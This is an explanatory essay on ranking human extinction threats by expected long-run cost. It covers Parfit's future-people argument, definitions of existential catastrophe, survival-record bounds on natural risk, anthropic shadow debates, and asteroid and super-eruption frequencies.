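# Comparing extinction threats: natural hazards, nuclear winter and climate change by their expected long-run cost

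## What is being compared and how a long-run cost is calculated

Risk researchers rank threats to humanity by multiplying the probability of each by the loss it would cause. The threats include natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, and human-made ones, chiefly nuclear war and climate change. Many researchers include in the loss the people who would never be born if humanity died out. This can raise the estimated loss from a threat many thousandfold and change the ranking.

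The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the argument for counting future people its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. He reasoned that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction could prevent almost all of civilised history.

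In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths and leaves 80 million survivors. Killing the survivors as well adds only 80 million deaths, but it also prevents the births of all their descendants. If a population of 8 billion, with lives of 80 years, would otherwise have lasted another million years, that is 100 trillion people, about 12,600 times the number killed in the 99% war. Over Parfit's billion years, the figure is a thousand times larger.

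The argument depends on the survivors of the 99% war recovering. If they die out after a few generations, or never regain anything like the old civilisation, most of the future is lost and the two wars have similar long-run costs.

Parfit thought that people with quite different moral views would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would mourn the loss of future happiness. Others, who care much more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the loss of future achievements. He conceded elsewhere in the book that he had found no satisfactory general theory of how to value extra lives. Parfit (2017) later argued against the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one, which implies that everyone could choose to have no children and so end human history without doing wrong. He called this kind of view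 deeply mistaken, though not obviously so. Anyone who accepts the principle will count only the deaths of existing people, and for them the two wars differ by 80 million deaths.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

*Extinction risk* is the probability that no humans remain alive. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines it over a stated period, without which the probability means little. Researchers often set the threshold somewhat above zero survivors, because a few scattered people could not keep the species going. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who helped to simulate a nuclear winter in 2007, told the blog Overcoming Bias that he was thinking of a minimum viable population of 1,000 to 5,000. Some forecasts count a fall below 5,000 people as extinction.

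*Existential catastrophe* is a wider term than *extinction*. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He called dangers that are both global and terminal existential risks. His later definition, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) repeat in *Extinction of the human species*, covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for a desirable future. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave many people alive, for instance after a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

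The wider term is closer to Parfit's reasoning, because extinction is only one way to lose the future, but it is harder to apply. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objects that what counts as humanity's potential depends on one's values. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes reducing existential risk first and working out what our potential is afterwards, in a "Long Reflection". Kemp replies that nobody can measure a risk to something that has not yet been defined. He also points to an odd result of one refined definition, on which humanity fails if it never reaches the highest feasible level of technology and economic output. Under that definition, a society that chose to stop growing in order to live within the planet's limits would have suffered an existential catastrophe, however long and happily it lived.

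In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves asks whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value. Potential is roughly the value of the best future still possible, while expected value is the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. A setback that leaves a very good future possible but very unlikely destroys nearly all of the expected value but little of the potential. Expected value is the natural choice for a cost calculation.

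Official American usage is narrower than Bostrom's. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions Pielke (2024) quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, limits existential risk to outcomes that would end in human extinction. RAND (2024), the research organisation that assessed six threats for the US government under the act, uses the term the same way. A permanent collapse with survivors is therefore an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense but only a global catastrophe in RAND's.

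A *global catastrophe* is an event that does serious harm worldwide, but researchers disagree about how serious the harm must be. Congress set no numerical threshold. The usual threshold is the death of at least 10% of humanity within months to years, and forecasters often use a five-year window. *No Place to Hide*, a study of regional resilience to such disasters, also uses the 10% threshold. Kemp and colleagues call a 10% loss "global decimation" and reserve "global catastrophic risk" for a loss of 25%. Both of their definitions also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They acknowledge that the thresholds are partly arbitrary. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% loss is 800 million deaths and a 25% loss is 2 billion.

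Whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends as much on the time window as on the percentage of people killed. Under a five-year limit, a war that starves a tenth of humanity in two years would count, but warming that kills the same number over eighty years would not.

The ranking of threats also depends on which term is used. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that many of the dangers they review, including nuclear war, could cause a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to wipe out the species on their own. The impact of a ten-kilometre-wide asteroid is far less likely than nuclear war on any plausible estimate, but it is one of the few natural events that might kill everyone.

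### Natural and anthropogenic threats

Researchers also sort the threats by origin. Natural risks come from hazards that existed before modern technology, such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and stellar explosions, while anthropogenic risks come from human activity. Researchers separate the two mostly because the available evidence differs. Humans have lived with asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years but with nuclear weapons only since 1945, so our long survival is evidence about the risk from asteroids but provides almost no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons.

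The boundary between natural and human-made risks is not clear. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival record to put a ceiling on natural risk, but its result covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over that time. It gives a natural disease that modern technology spreads further as a borderline case. A virus that jumps from an animal to a hunter might once have died out in a single valley, but an aircraft can now carry it to another continent within a day. Solar storms are also hard to classify, because they do nothing to people without electricity but could black out a country that depends on it.

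A common approach to such cases splits risk into the hazard itself, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and, in some versions, their response. In the virus and solar storm examples, the hazard is ancient but the exposure and vulnerability are modern.

### The formula

An expected cost is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the loss if it happens, summed over the possible outcomes. A long-run cost is an expected cost that includes the lives and welfare of future generations. For one threat over a set period, usually a century:

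expected long-run cost = P(event) × [deaths now + P(extinction or permanent collapse given the event) × value of the future lost]

In symbols, C = P(E) × [D + P(X | E) × V], where the upright bar means "given".

P(E) is the chance that the event happens in the period. For asteroids and eruptions, craters and ash layers show how often such events have occurred. No comparable record exists for war between states with large nuclear arsenals, so estimates of its probability rely on the short history since 1945 and on expert judgement.

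D is the number of people alive at the time who die in the event or its aftermath. For nuclear winter and warming, researchers estimate D by simulating the climate and then the harvests, and they use assumptions about trade, food stores and heat to turn the results into deaths. An error in an early step carries through to the estimate of D.

P(X | E) is the probability that, given a catastrophe, nobody survives or the survivors never rebuild. It turns Parfit's comparison into a question of fact. When Overcoming Bias asked Oman a version of this question, he gave an estimate but said he had no good feel for how big the jump is between a disaster that affects 99% of people and one that affects everyone. Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no frequency to measure, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins concede that scholars here must "fumble in the dark". Researchers instead argue from past eruptions,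 the fate of other species and the places where a remnant might hold out.

V is the value of the future that disappears. Scientists can give some estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable, but whether to count future people in full, at a discount or not at all is an ethical choice that scholars dispute. D and V also need a common unit, such as lives, years of life or money. A permanent collapse might destroy only part of V, so a careful calculation has separate terms for extinction and collapse.

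Two invented threats show how the factors trade off. Threat A has a 1 in 10 chance of striking in a century. If it strikes, it kills a billion people and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Threat B has a one-in-a-million chance of striking in a century. If it strikes, it kills nearly all 8 billion people and has a 1 in 2 chance of causing extinction.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
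| Expected deaths among people now alive | 100 million | 8,000 |
| Chance of extinction in the century | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Long-run cost if the future would hold 100 trillion lives | 110 million lives | 50 million lives |
| Long-run cost if the future would hold 100 quadrillion lives | 10.1 billion lives | 50 billion lives |

Threat A is much worse for people alive today, but threat B is more likely to cause human extinction. Which has the higher long-run cost depends on V. If the future lasts a million years at today's population, A costs about twice as much as B; if it lasts a billion years, B costs about five times as much as A. Two researchers who agree on all the scientific facts about these threats could therefore still rank them in opposite orders if they use different values of V.

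The formula can count the same loss more than once when one threat makes another more likely or more harmful. Kemp argues that no single hazard is an existential risk, and he illustrates this with an imagined extinction. The world is 4 °C warmer by 2075, and NATO sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to dim the sunlight. The resulting disputes lead to nuclear war. The nuclear winter halts the spraying, and the suppressed heat returns within decades while an altered smallpox virus spreads from an abandoned laboratory. An analyst could attribute the whole loss to warming, the war or the virus, but attributing it to all three would count it three times. One remedy is to estimate how much lower the total risk would be without a given threat. This includes *indirect risk*, the part of a threat that works by raising the chance or harm of other threats. The threats' shares can still add up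 to more than the total, because removing any one of them might have prevented the extinction.

### From yearly to century risk

Geologists and astronomers tend to state probabilities per year, while much of the debate about extinction is about the next century. If an event has a probability p each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through a hundred years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times. The chance of at least one event in a century is therefore

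1 − (1 − p)^100

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. The figure is not 100% because some centuries contain the event more than once and others not at all. For rare events, multiplying the yearly chance by 100 is accurate enough. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 gives 0.995% per century, compared with 1% by multiplication.

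Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the continuous form of the same rule, 1 − e^(−μt), where μ is the yearly rate and t the number of years. Both forms assume a constant rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend that assumption for natural extinction with the fossil record, in which a constant risk fits the survival of many groups of species well. The assumption suits nuclear war less, since the danger rises and falls with politics, so there one multiplies together the survival chances of the individual years.

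If the yearly chance p is uncertain, putting a best guess for it into the formula overstates the century risk, and the error grows with the uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of some war is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is 1%, for which the formula gives a century risk of 63%, but the century risk averaged over the two possibilities is 43%.

### A sudden shock and a slow change

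Nuclear winter fits this model of a yearly chance fairly well, because the war may never happen, and if it does, soot dims the sun for some years and then clears. Warming, by contrast, is already under way and will last for centuries, so the uncertainty is about how far it goes. Instead of a single P(E), a calculation for climate change needs a probability for each level of warming, the deaths and chance of extinction at that level, and a sum over all the levels. Nuclear winter needs a similar sum over amounts of soot, multiplied by the chance of war.

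Measuring by the century also works poorly for warming. Kemp and colleagues classify a rise of 3 °C or more by 2100 as extreme climate change, but they stress that high concentrations of greenhouse gases remain possible after 2100 even if emissions soon begin to fall. A calculation that stops in 2100 leaves out later harm, which may be most of the total for a slow threat.

Oman said it probably also matters a good deal to the odds of extinction whether the disturbance fades after several years or is constant. Food stores and fishing might keep a small number of people alive through a few lost harvests. People facing a lasting change in climate would have more time to prepare, but they would have to move or find other ways of growing food, because the old conditions would not return.

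## What humanity's survival so far says about natural extinction risk

Anatomically modern humans have survived at least 200,000 years of impacts, eruptions, ice ages and epidemics. If natural extinction were likely in any given year, they would almost certainly have died out long ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this observation to put an upper bound on natural extinction risk. Adding up separate estimates for each known hazard would require a probability of extinction for events that nobody has seen. The survival record avoids this problem, and it also covers every natural hazard our ancestors faced, including those nobody has discovered.

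### Deriving the bound

If the yearly rate of natural extinction, μ, has stayed constant, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 490 million. At 1 in a million a year, it is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Humanity's survival for that long is about 400 million times more probable under the lower rate, which is very strong evidence against the higher one.

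To get a bound, one decides how improbable the record must be under a given rate before rejecting that rate. If L is this threshold, the highest acceptable rate is the one for which e^(−μt) = L, which gives

μ = ln(1/L) / t

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mainly use two thresholds. A threshold of one in a million gives a bound that they hold with near certainty. Since ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, dividing by 200,000 years gives a rate of 0.000069, so the yearly chance of natural extinction is below about 1 in 14,000. A threshold of 1 in 10 gives a tighter bound, 1 in 87,000, which they hold with modest confidence. (Strictly, they compare each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, but survival is almost certain under that baseline, so the comparison hardly changes the numbers.)

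The bound also depends on when the record starts. The 200,000-year figure comes from Ethiopian fossils. A Moroccan fossil is about 315,000 years old, though its skull may be more primitive. The record could also start with the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, or with the origin of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk below (one-in-a-million threshold) | Risk per century | Yearly risk below (1-in-10 threshold) | Risk per century |
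|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 42,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be far lower. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2022) makes a central estimate using a standard rule for events that have never happened. The rule puts the chance per period at about 1 divided by three times the number of periods so far. For 200,000 years, this gives about 2 in a million a year, or 0.02% a century. The same rule applied to the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper gives about 0.4% a year, but that figure mostly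 reflects how short the record is and does not measure the danger from nuclear weapons.

A likelihood also differs from the probability that a rate is correct. Someone who was strongly convinced beforehand that the rate was high could still believe in a fairly high rate after seeing the record, though the conviction would have to be extreme to outweigh a factor of a million.

### Comparing the bound with human-made risks

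Suppose the chance of extinction from nuclear war, or from climate change, were 1 in 1,000 over the next century. The most cautious bound allows a natural risk of 0.5% a century, which is higher. The 1-in-10 bound from the same 200,000 years is also slightly above 1 in 1,000. Only the record of the whole genus puts natural risk below 1 in 1,000 a century at both thresholds, with upper bounds of about 1 in 8,700 at the weaker threshold and about 1 in 1,400 at the stricter one.

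The bound from the longer record of *Homo* may understate the extinction risk to any one species. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several species of *Homo* were alive at once for much of the last 2 million years. Applying this bound to *Homo sapiens* assumes that our extinction rate is no higher than that of our predecessors.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compare the bound with the extinction risk in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction through nuclear winter, his estimate implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the most cautious bound on natural risk. However, the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and 1962 was probably among the most dangerous years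 of the nuclear age.

### Observation selection effects

Humanity's survival so far may be misleading evidence about natural extinction risk. Only members of a surviving species can check its record, so they will always find that it survived, however dangerous the past was. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses a very large volcanic eruption to show how survivors can underestimate a risk by looking at their own past. Suppose the eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and humans survive in all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and humans survive in 50. Survivors therefore live in 550 worlds, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The real chance is 5.5 times the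 frequency survivors would find in the geological record. This ratio grows as the event gets deadlier, and it is infinite for an event nobody could survive.

Ćirković and colleagues call the hidden part of history the "anthropic shadow". They think it matters most for hazards whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic deposits. It affects evidence from elsewhere less. For example, astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, which had no effect on whether humans evolved.

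Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how far such a bias could distort their own bound. They assume that a species can study its past only after it reaches some further stage, such as language, writing or science. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that the species reached that stage. The result depends on how the time needed to get there varies, and they try four possibilities:

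- A single chance event with a constant rate, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible.
- A single event that becomes more likely over time, for instance because growing populations speed up cultural change.
- Several chance events that must happen in sequence, such as successive advances in tools and culture.
- A fixed waiting time, with no role for chance.

If science depends on a single event that occurs at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, the most cautious bound on extinction risk would rise only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 a year, and the 1-in-10 bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, if extinction were very likely, the few species that produced scientists would be the ones that did so quickly. For example, if extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took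 a million, the rare species that developed science would usually have done so within about 1,000 years, and its scientists would find a short record of survival. Humanity's 200,000-year record is therefore still strong evidence against a high extinction rate.

The second and third possibilities give similar results as long as early success remains possible. In the same example, the lucky lineages would have records of about 2,000 years with either two steps or a moderately rising rate.

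If science instead always takes exactly τ years to develop, the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)). When τ and the record length t are both 200,000 years, the exponent is zero and the likelihood is 1 for every extinction rate μ. The record then gives no information about the rate, because every species with scientists would have a record at least that long, including species that faced a high risk and survived by luck.

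Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, they put the odds of humanity lasting 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million, although their own formula gives about 1 in 490 million. Anyone who accepts that humanity survived against such odds should also allow that science might have arrived early by chance, but the fixed-time model gives that a probability of zero. Models in which the time is nearly fixed have the same fault. For a 200,000-year record to be typical at the most cautious bound, science would have to require about 16 steps in sequence, which would leave less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of it arriving within 10,000 years.

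Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of them in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing of modern behaviour varied by more than 100,000 years. This is better evidence against an exact waiting time for science than against a long minimum one, because it does not show that science could have arrived within 10,000 years. Even if science needed at least 100,000 years, half of the survival record would still count, and the most cautious upper bound on natural extinction risk would only double, to about 1 in 7,000 a year.

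### Does the anthropic shadow exist?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed, even if the waiting time for science is fixed. In his view, the corrected calculation discards evidence because it assumes from the start that humans survived long enough to do science, and counts only the further evidence from their age. But if science takes 200,000 years to develop, surviving that long is itself evidence that the extinction rate is low.

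Thomas combines two facts, that humans have survived to the present and that they became able to study their past before now. For a given extinction rate μ, the probability of both is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species that survives for t years develops science in that time. That chance does not depend on μ, so it drops out when one compares values of μ, leaving the original likelihood and bound.

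To support this, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. Jill looks at the geological record, sees that humans have avoided extinction, and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, a human, knows the same facts. Their evidence differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect an estimate of the rate of eruptions. He accepts that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and over a long record the two effects cancel out.

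The main question is whether the existence of people who can ask about the risk is evidence about it. A possible objection to Thomas is that, in a large enough universe, some species would survive by luck to ask this question whatever the extinction rate. Thomas acknowledges that his conclusion depends on disputed views about when people should match their beliefs to known chances and how they should reason about their own place in the world.

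Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks instead that survivorship bias does hide some of the danger. He estimates that correcting for it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave at least millions of years. He worries more that a planet-sterilising catastrophe may be overdue, so that small human actions could trigger it. If he is right, the extra danger in the coming century comes mainly from human activity.

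Unless science develops on a nearly fixed timetable, the constant-rate model's corrected and uncorrected bounds on human extinction risk differ by less than a factor of two, so this dispute has little effect on the estimates.

### Evidence from other species

Extinction rates of other species are less open to the same bias, because the extinction of an ancient mammal has little to do with whether humans became scientists. Estimates from mammal fossils run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for a typical species. Another estimate, for mammals of the last 66 million years, is 0.4 per million species-years, or 1 in 2.5 million per year. Methods based on genetic family trees give even lower rates, but some researchers dispute these methods.

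All of these rates are far below the bound of 1 in 14,000. However, the highest mammal rate is somewhat above the genus-wide bound of 1 in 870,000, so the mammal data support that tighter bound less clearly. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything, but large bodies and long generations sometimes go with a higher risk.

The survival times of our closest relatives imply similar risks. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. If the extinction rate is constant, those medians correspond to yearly risks of about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million, just below the genus-wide upper bound. These figures may overstate the natural risk, since our lineage probably drove some other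 hominins to extinction.

Mass extinctions are much rarer. There have been 18 in the last 541 million years, counting the smaller ones, or about one every 30 million years. The largest impacts and stellar explosions are also millions of years apart, which fits a low natural risk.

### Catastrophes that would destroy the planet

Some imaginable disasters would kill all life on Earth, so the survival of other species can't be used to check estimates of their risk. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) looks for a bound on the rate of such events that survivorship bias cannot affect. It starts from the fear that particle accelerators might create a black hole that swallows the Earth, produce a "strangelet" that converts ordinary matter into a different form, or cause empty space to decay into a lower energy state. It also covers impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray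 bursts severe enough to sterilise the planet.

Researchers can check for most of these events by looking at other objects in space. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes, and plenty of stars are more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way because it would spread at the speed of light. Nobody could see it before it arrived, so every observer would see an undamaged universe.

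Tegmark and Bostrom estimate the risk from the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes often destroyed regions of space, few regions would last long enough for observers to evolve on late-forming planets, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. They take an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiply it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. Then they calculate how often an observer would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. The time life takes to evolve intelligence is unknown, but it cancels out of the calculation.

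The Earth would be unlikely to have formed as late as it did if τ, the average time between catastrophes that destroy or sterilise a planet, were short. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and more than 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence. The 1.1-billion-year limit implies a risk of less than about 1 in 10 million a century. Thomas thinks that planet formation is an unnecessary step in the argument, and that the survival of our region of space alone gives a stronger limit of 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence.

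Either limit is more than a thousand times tighter than the genus-wide bound, but it covers only catastrophes that would permanently sterilise or destroy the planet and whose frequency does not depend on human activity. An asteroid that killed every human but spared bacteria would not count, nor would a nuclear war. For particle accelerators, Tegmark and Bostrom reason that nature produces comparable collisions at least a thousand times as often, which limits the yearly risk to about 1 in a trillion.

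### Is modern civilisation more fragile?

Baum accepts that 200,000 years of survival is some evidence that no natural hazard is both common and impossible for humans to survive. But he objects that this record comes from people whose exposure and vulnerability were very different from ours. Some natural risks may have fallen because humans are now more numerous and better equipped, but others may have risen.

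Baum's examples include faster-spreading disease and solar storms that damage power grids. He also argues that an ancient epidemic could have wiped out an isolated group without leaving a clear archaeological trace, so diseases that would be far more dangerous today may be missing from the record. Natural events could also set off false alarms of nuclear attack. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it ahead of an attack. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space exploded on or above the Earth and provoked a military reaction. A similar explosion could lead a country to launch nuclear weapons by mistake.

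Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their bound does not cover risks that have grown, but it can be used to calculate how much modern conditions must have added. If natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the risk by at least 14 under the most cautious bound, or by at least 870 under the genus-wide one. Nearly all of the risk would then come from the way we live now, so it would make more sense to count it as human-made. Likewise, the asteroid only triggers the mistaken launch, so the deaths belong in the estimate for nuclear war.

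This reply clarifies the accounting but does not remove the extra danger. The size of that danger depends on the mechanism. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, who report the genus-wide bound alongside Baum's warning, know of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. Baum does not estimate the size of the risks and says only that some of them may be large.

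His objection is stronger for the collapse of civilisation. Nearly all of his examples threaten power, trade and food supplies more directly than they threaten the survival of the last few thousand people, and he presumes that collapse is more likely than extinction. For the long-run cost, Baum weights collapse near 0 if survivors would almost certainly recover and at 1 if it would be as bad as extinction. He thinks too little is known to assume either value.

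We can learn little about this part of the risk from humanity's long survival, because civilisation is so young. Baum puts its age at about 10,000 years. With the same formula and the 1-in-10 threshold, 10,000 years without a permanent worldwide collapse gives an upper bound of about 2% a century. If we count only the 200 years of industrial civilisation, the bound is almost 70% a century, which rules out very little.

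## How often asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions strike

Humanity's survival record sets an upper limit on the total natural risk, but it can't be used to estimate the risk from each hazard separately. To do that, researchers count craters and ash layers, measure sulphur in polar ice, and search the sky for objects that could hit the Earth. This evidence is a fairly good guide to how often each kind of event happens, but a much poorer guide to how large an event would have to be to bring down civilisation or kill everyone.

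### Asteroids

Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated the rate for objects more than 140 metres wide. They generated 5 million imaginary objects, with orbits that match a model of the real population near the Earth, and used NASA software to follow each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives each object a 4 in a billion chance of impact per year. With an estimated 22,800 real objects of this size, that rate implies one impact about every 11,000 years. With only three hits in the simulation, one more or fewer would change the estimated rate by a third. Two other recent studies estimated one impact every 25,000 years.

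These figures are long-run averages, but the asteroids' present orbits largely determine whether any will hit in the next hundred years. Once astronomers have tracked an object for long enough, they can calculate its future path. No known object over 140 metres has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, so the remaining risk comes from undiscovered objects. Researchers estimate how many there are by working out which asteroids telescopes tend to miss and correcting the count.

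The search for objects over 1 kilometre wide is nearly complete. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report Ord's estimate that the chance of such an impact in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000, based on surveys that had found 95% of these objects. If the missing 5% are as likely to hit as the rest, the estimate would have been 20 times higher without the surveys, or about 1 in 6,000. The surveys lowered the estimate by showing that this century is very probably one of the many without a large impact. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), in its risk report for 2026, put the share found at more than 96%, or 878 objects, which leaves fewer than 40 to find.

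Surveys of smaller objects are much less complete. US law required NASA to find 90% of objects over 140 metres by 2020, but recent estimates of the share found range from 38% to 55%. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) estimates that only 26–34% of objects over about 100 metres have been found. By early 2025 astronomers had found only two objects from outside the solar system, and Nugent and colleagues could not rule out that surveys systematically miss them.

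The asteroid size that would threaten civilisation is much less certain than the impact rate. A large impact would throw up dust, start fires across continents as hot debris fell back, and release sulphur dioxide. In the worst cases the dust could block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis. Modellers usually assume that objects under 300 metres cause only local damage, and many writers treat 1 kilometre as the point where global effects begin. A 2010 report by the US National Academies gives 3 kilometres as the best estimate of the threshold for a global catastrophe. No modern observations exist to test these figures. In a NASA presentation, Mathias (2019) described the standard model of global effects as based entirely on assumptions rather than specific physics.

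*Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (Baum, 2018) argues that there may be no sharp size threshold above which an asteroid causes a global catastrophe. It proposes that policymakers treat any asteroid over 100 metres as one that could cause global environmental harm, as a safety margin rather than a prediction of catastrophe at that size. Lowering the threshold from 1 kilometre to 100 metres makes the risk much less well known, because astronomers have found nearly all the objects over 1 kilometre but at most about a third of those over 100 metres. Undiscovered objects over 140 metres are at least 200 times more likely to hit this century than those over 1 kilometre.

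Extinction would probably take a much larger asteroid. The one that struck Mexico 66 million years ago, and probably killed off the dinosaurs, was about 10 kilometres wide. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, used a rate of 1 in 100 million a year for impacts of this size, which fits with one in the last 66 million years. He thought it very plausible that humans would be among the species that died out, and allowed up to a factor of ten for the chance that they would survive. That gives an extinction risk of 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year, or 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million a century. The risk this century is probably lower still, because astronomers have probably found all the near-Earth asteroids of this size, though comets from the outer solar system are harder to catalogue. Some scholars think some people would survive even a 10-kilometre impact. Popular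 Science's *How Big Would A Meteorite Have To Be* estimates that killing everyone would take an object about 60 miles (nearly 100 kilometres) wide.

Some people who assessed the safety of particle colliders discussed Kent's figure as a yardstick. Under this "asteroid test", an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent found this unconvincing. An unavoidable natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one, and some asteroid impacts could be avoided anyway. NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid moon about 150 metres wide in 2022 and shortened its orbit by 33 minutes. A similar mission could deflect an asteroid of that size, given years or decades of warning.

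### Volcanic eruptions

Volcanologists rank eruptions by the mass of material ejected, on a scale where each step up in magnitude means ten times more mass. The Icelandic eruption that grounded European flights in 2010 was magnitude 4, and the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia was magnitude 7. A super-eruption is magnitude 8 or higher, which means it ejects at least a trillion tonnes. Toba, in Sumatra, was about 9.1.

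Eruptions are hard to count mainly because many old ones have left no known trace. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, started with a database of 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years. For most sizes, they used only the recent period in which the record looked complete. For the largest eruptions, they used the whole 100,000 years and allowed for missing ones. They then fitted a smooth curve through all the sizes, so the many smaller eruptions helped them estimate the rate of the rare large ones.

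Rougier and colleagues estimated that an eruption of magnitude 8 or more happens about once every 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000. An earlier study had put the interval at between 45,000 and 714,000 years. The new estimate implies that geologists have missed up to eight eruptions of around magnitude 8, compared with four on record. Rougier and colleagues admit that this seems high, though it fits the gaps in the record.

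The volcano researchers Cassidy and Mani estimate that eruptions the size of Toba occur once every 60,000 to 6 million years, using the same statistical model. The range is wide because only one such eruption has occurred in the last 100,000 years. Estimates for the largest eruptions also depend on the maximum magnitude the model allows, which Rougier and colleagues set at 9.3.

Ice cores provide a separate record, because volcanic sulphur settles on the ice sheets. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) found 75 sulphur peaks in an Antarctic core that correspond to eruptions of magnitude 7 or more, which is one every 2,700 years. Another ice-core study, which Cassidy and Mani prefer, gives one every 625 years. These rates imply a chance of between about 4% and 15% of at least one such eruption this century.

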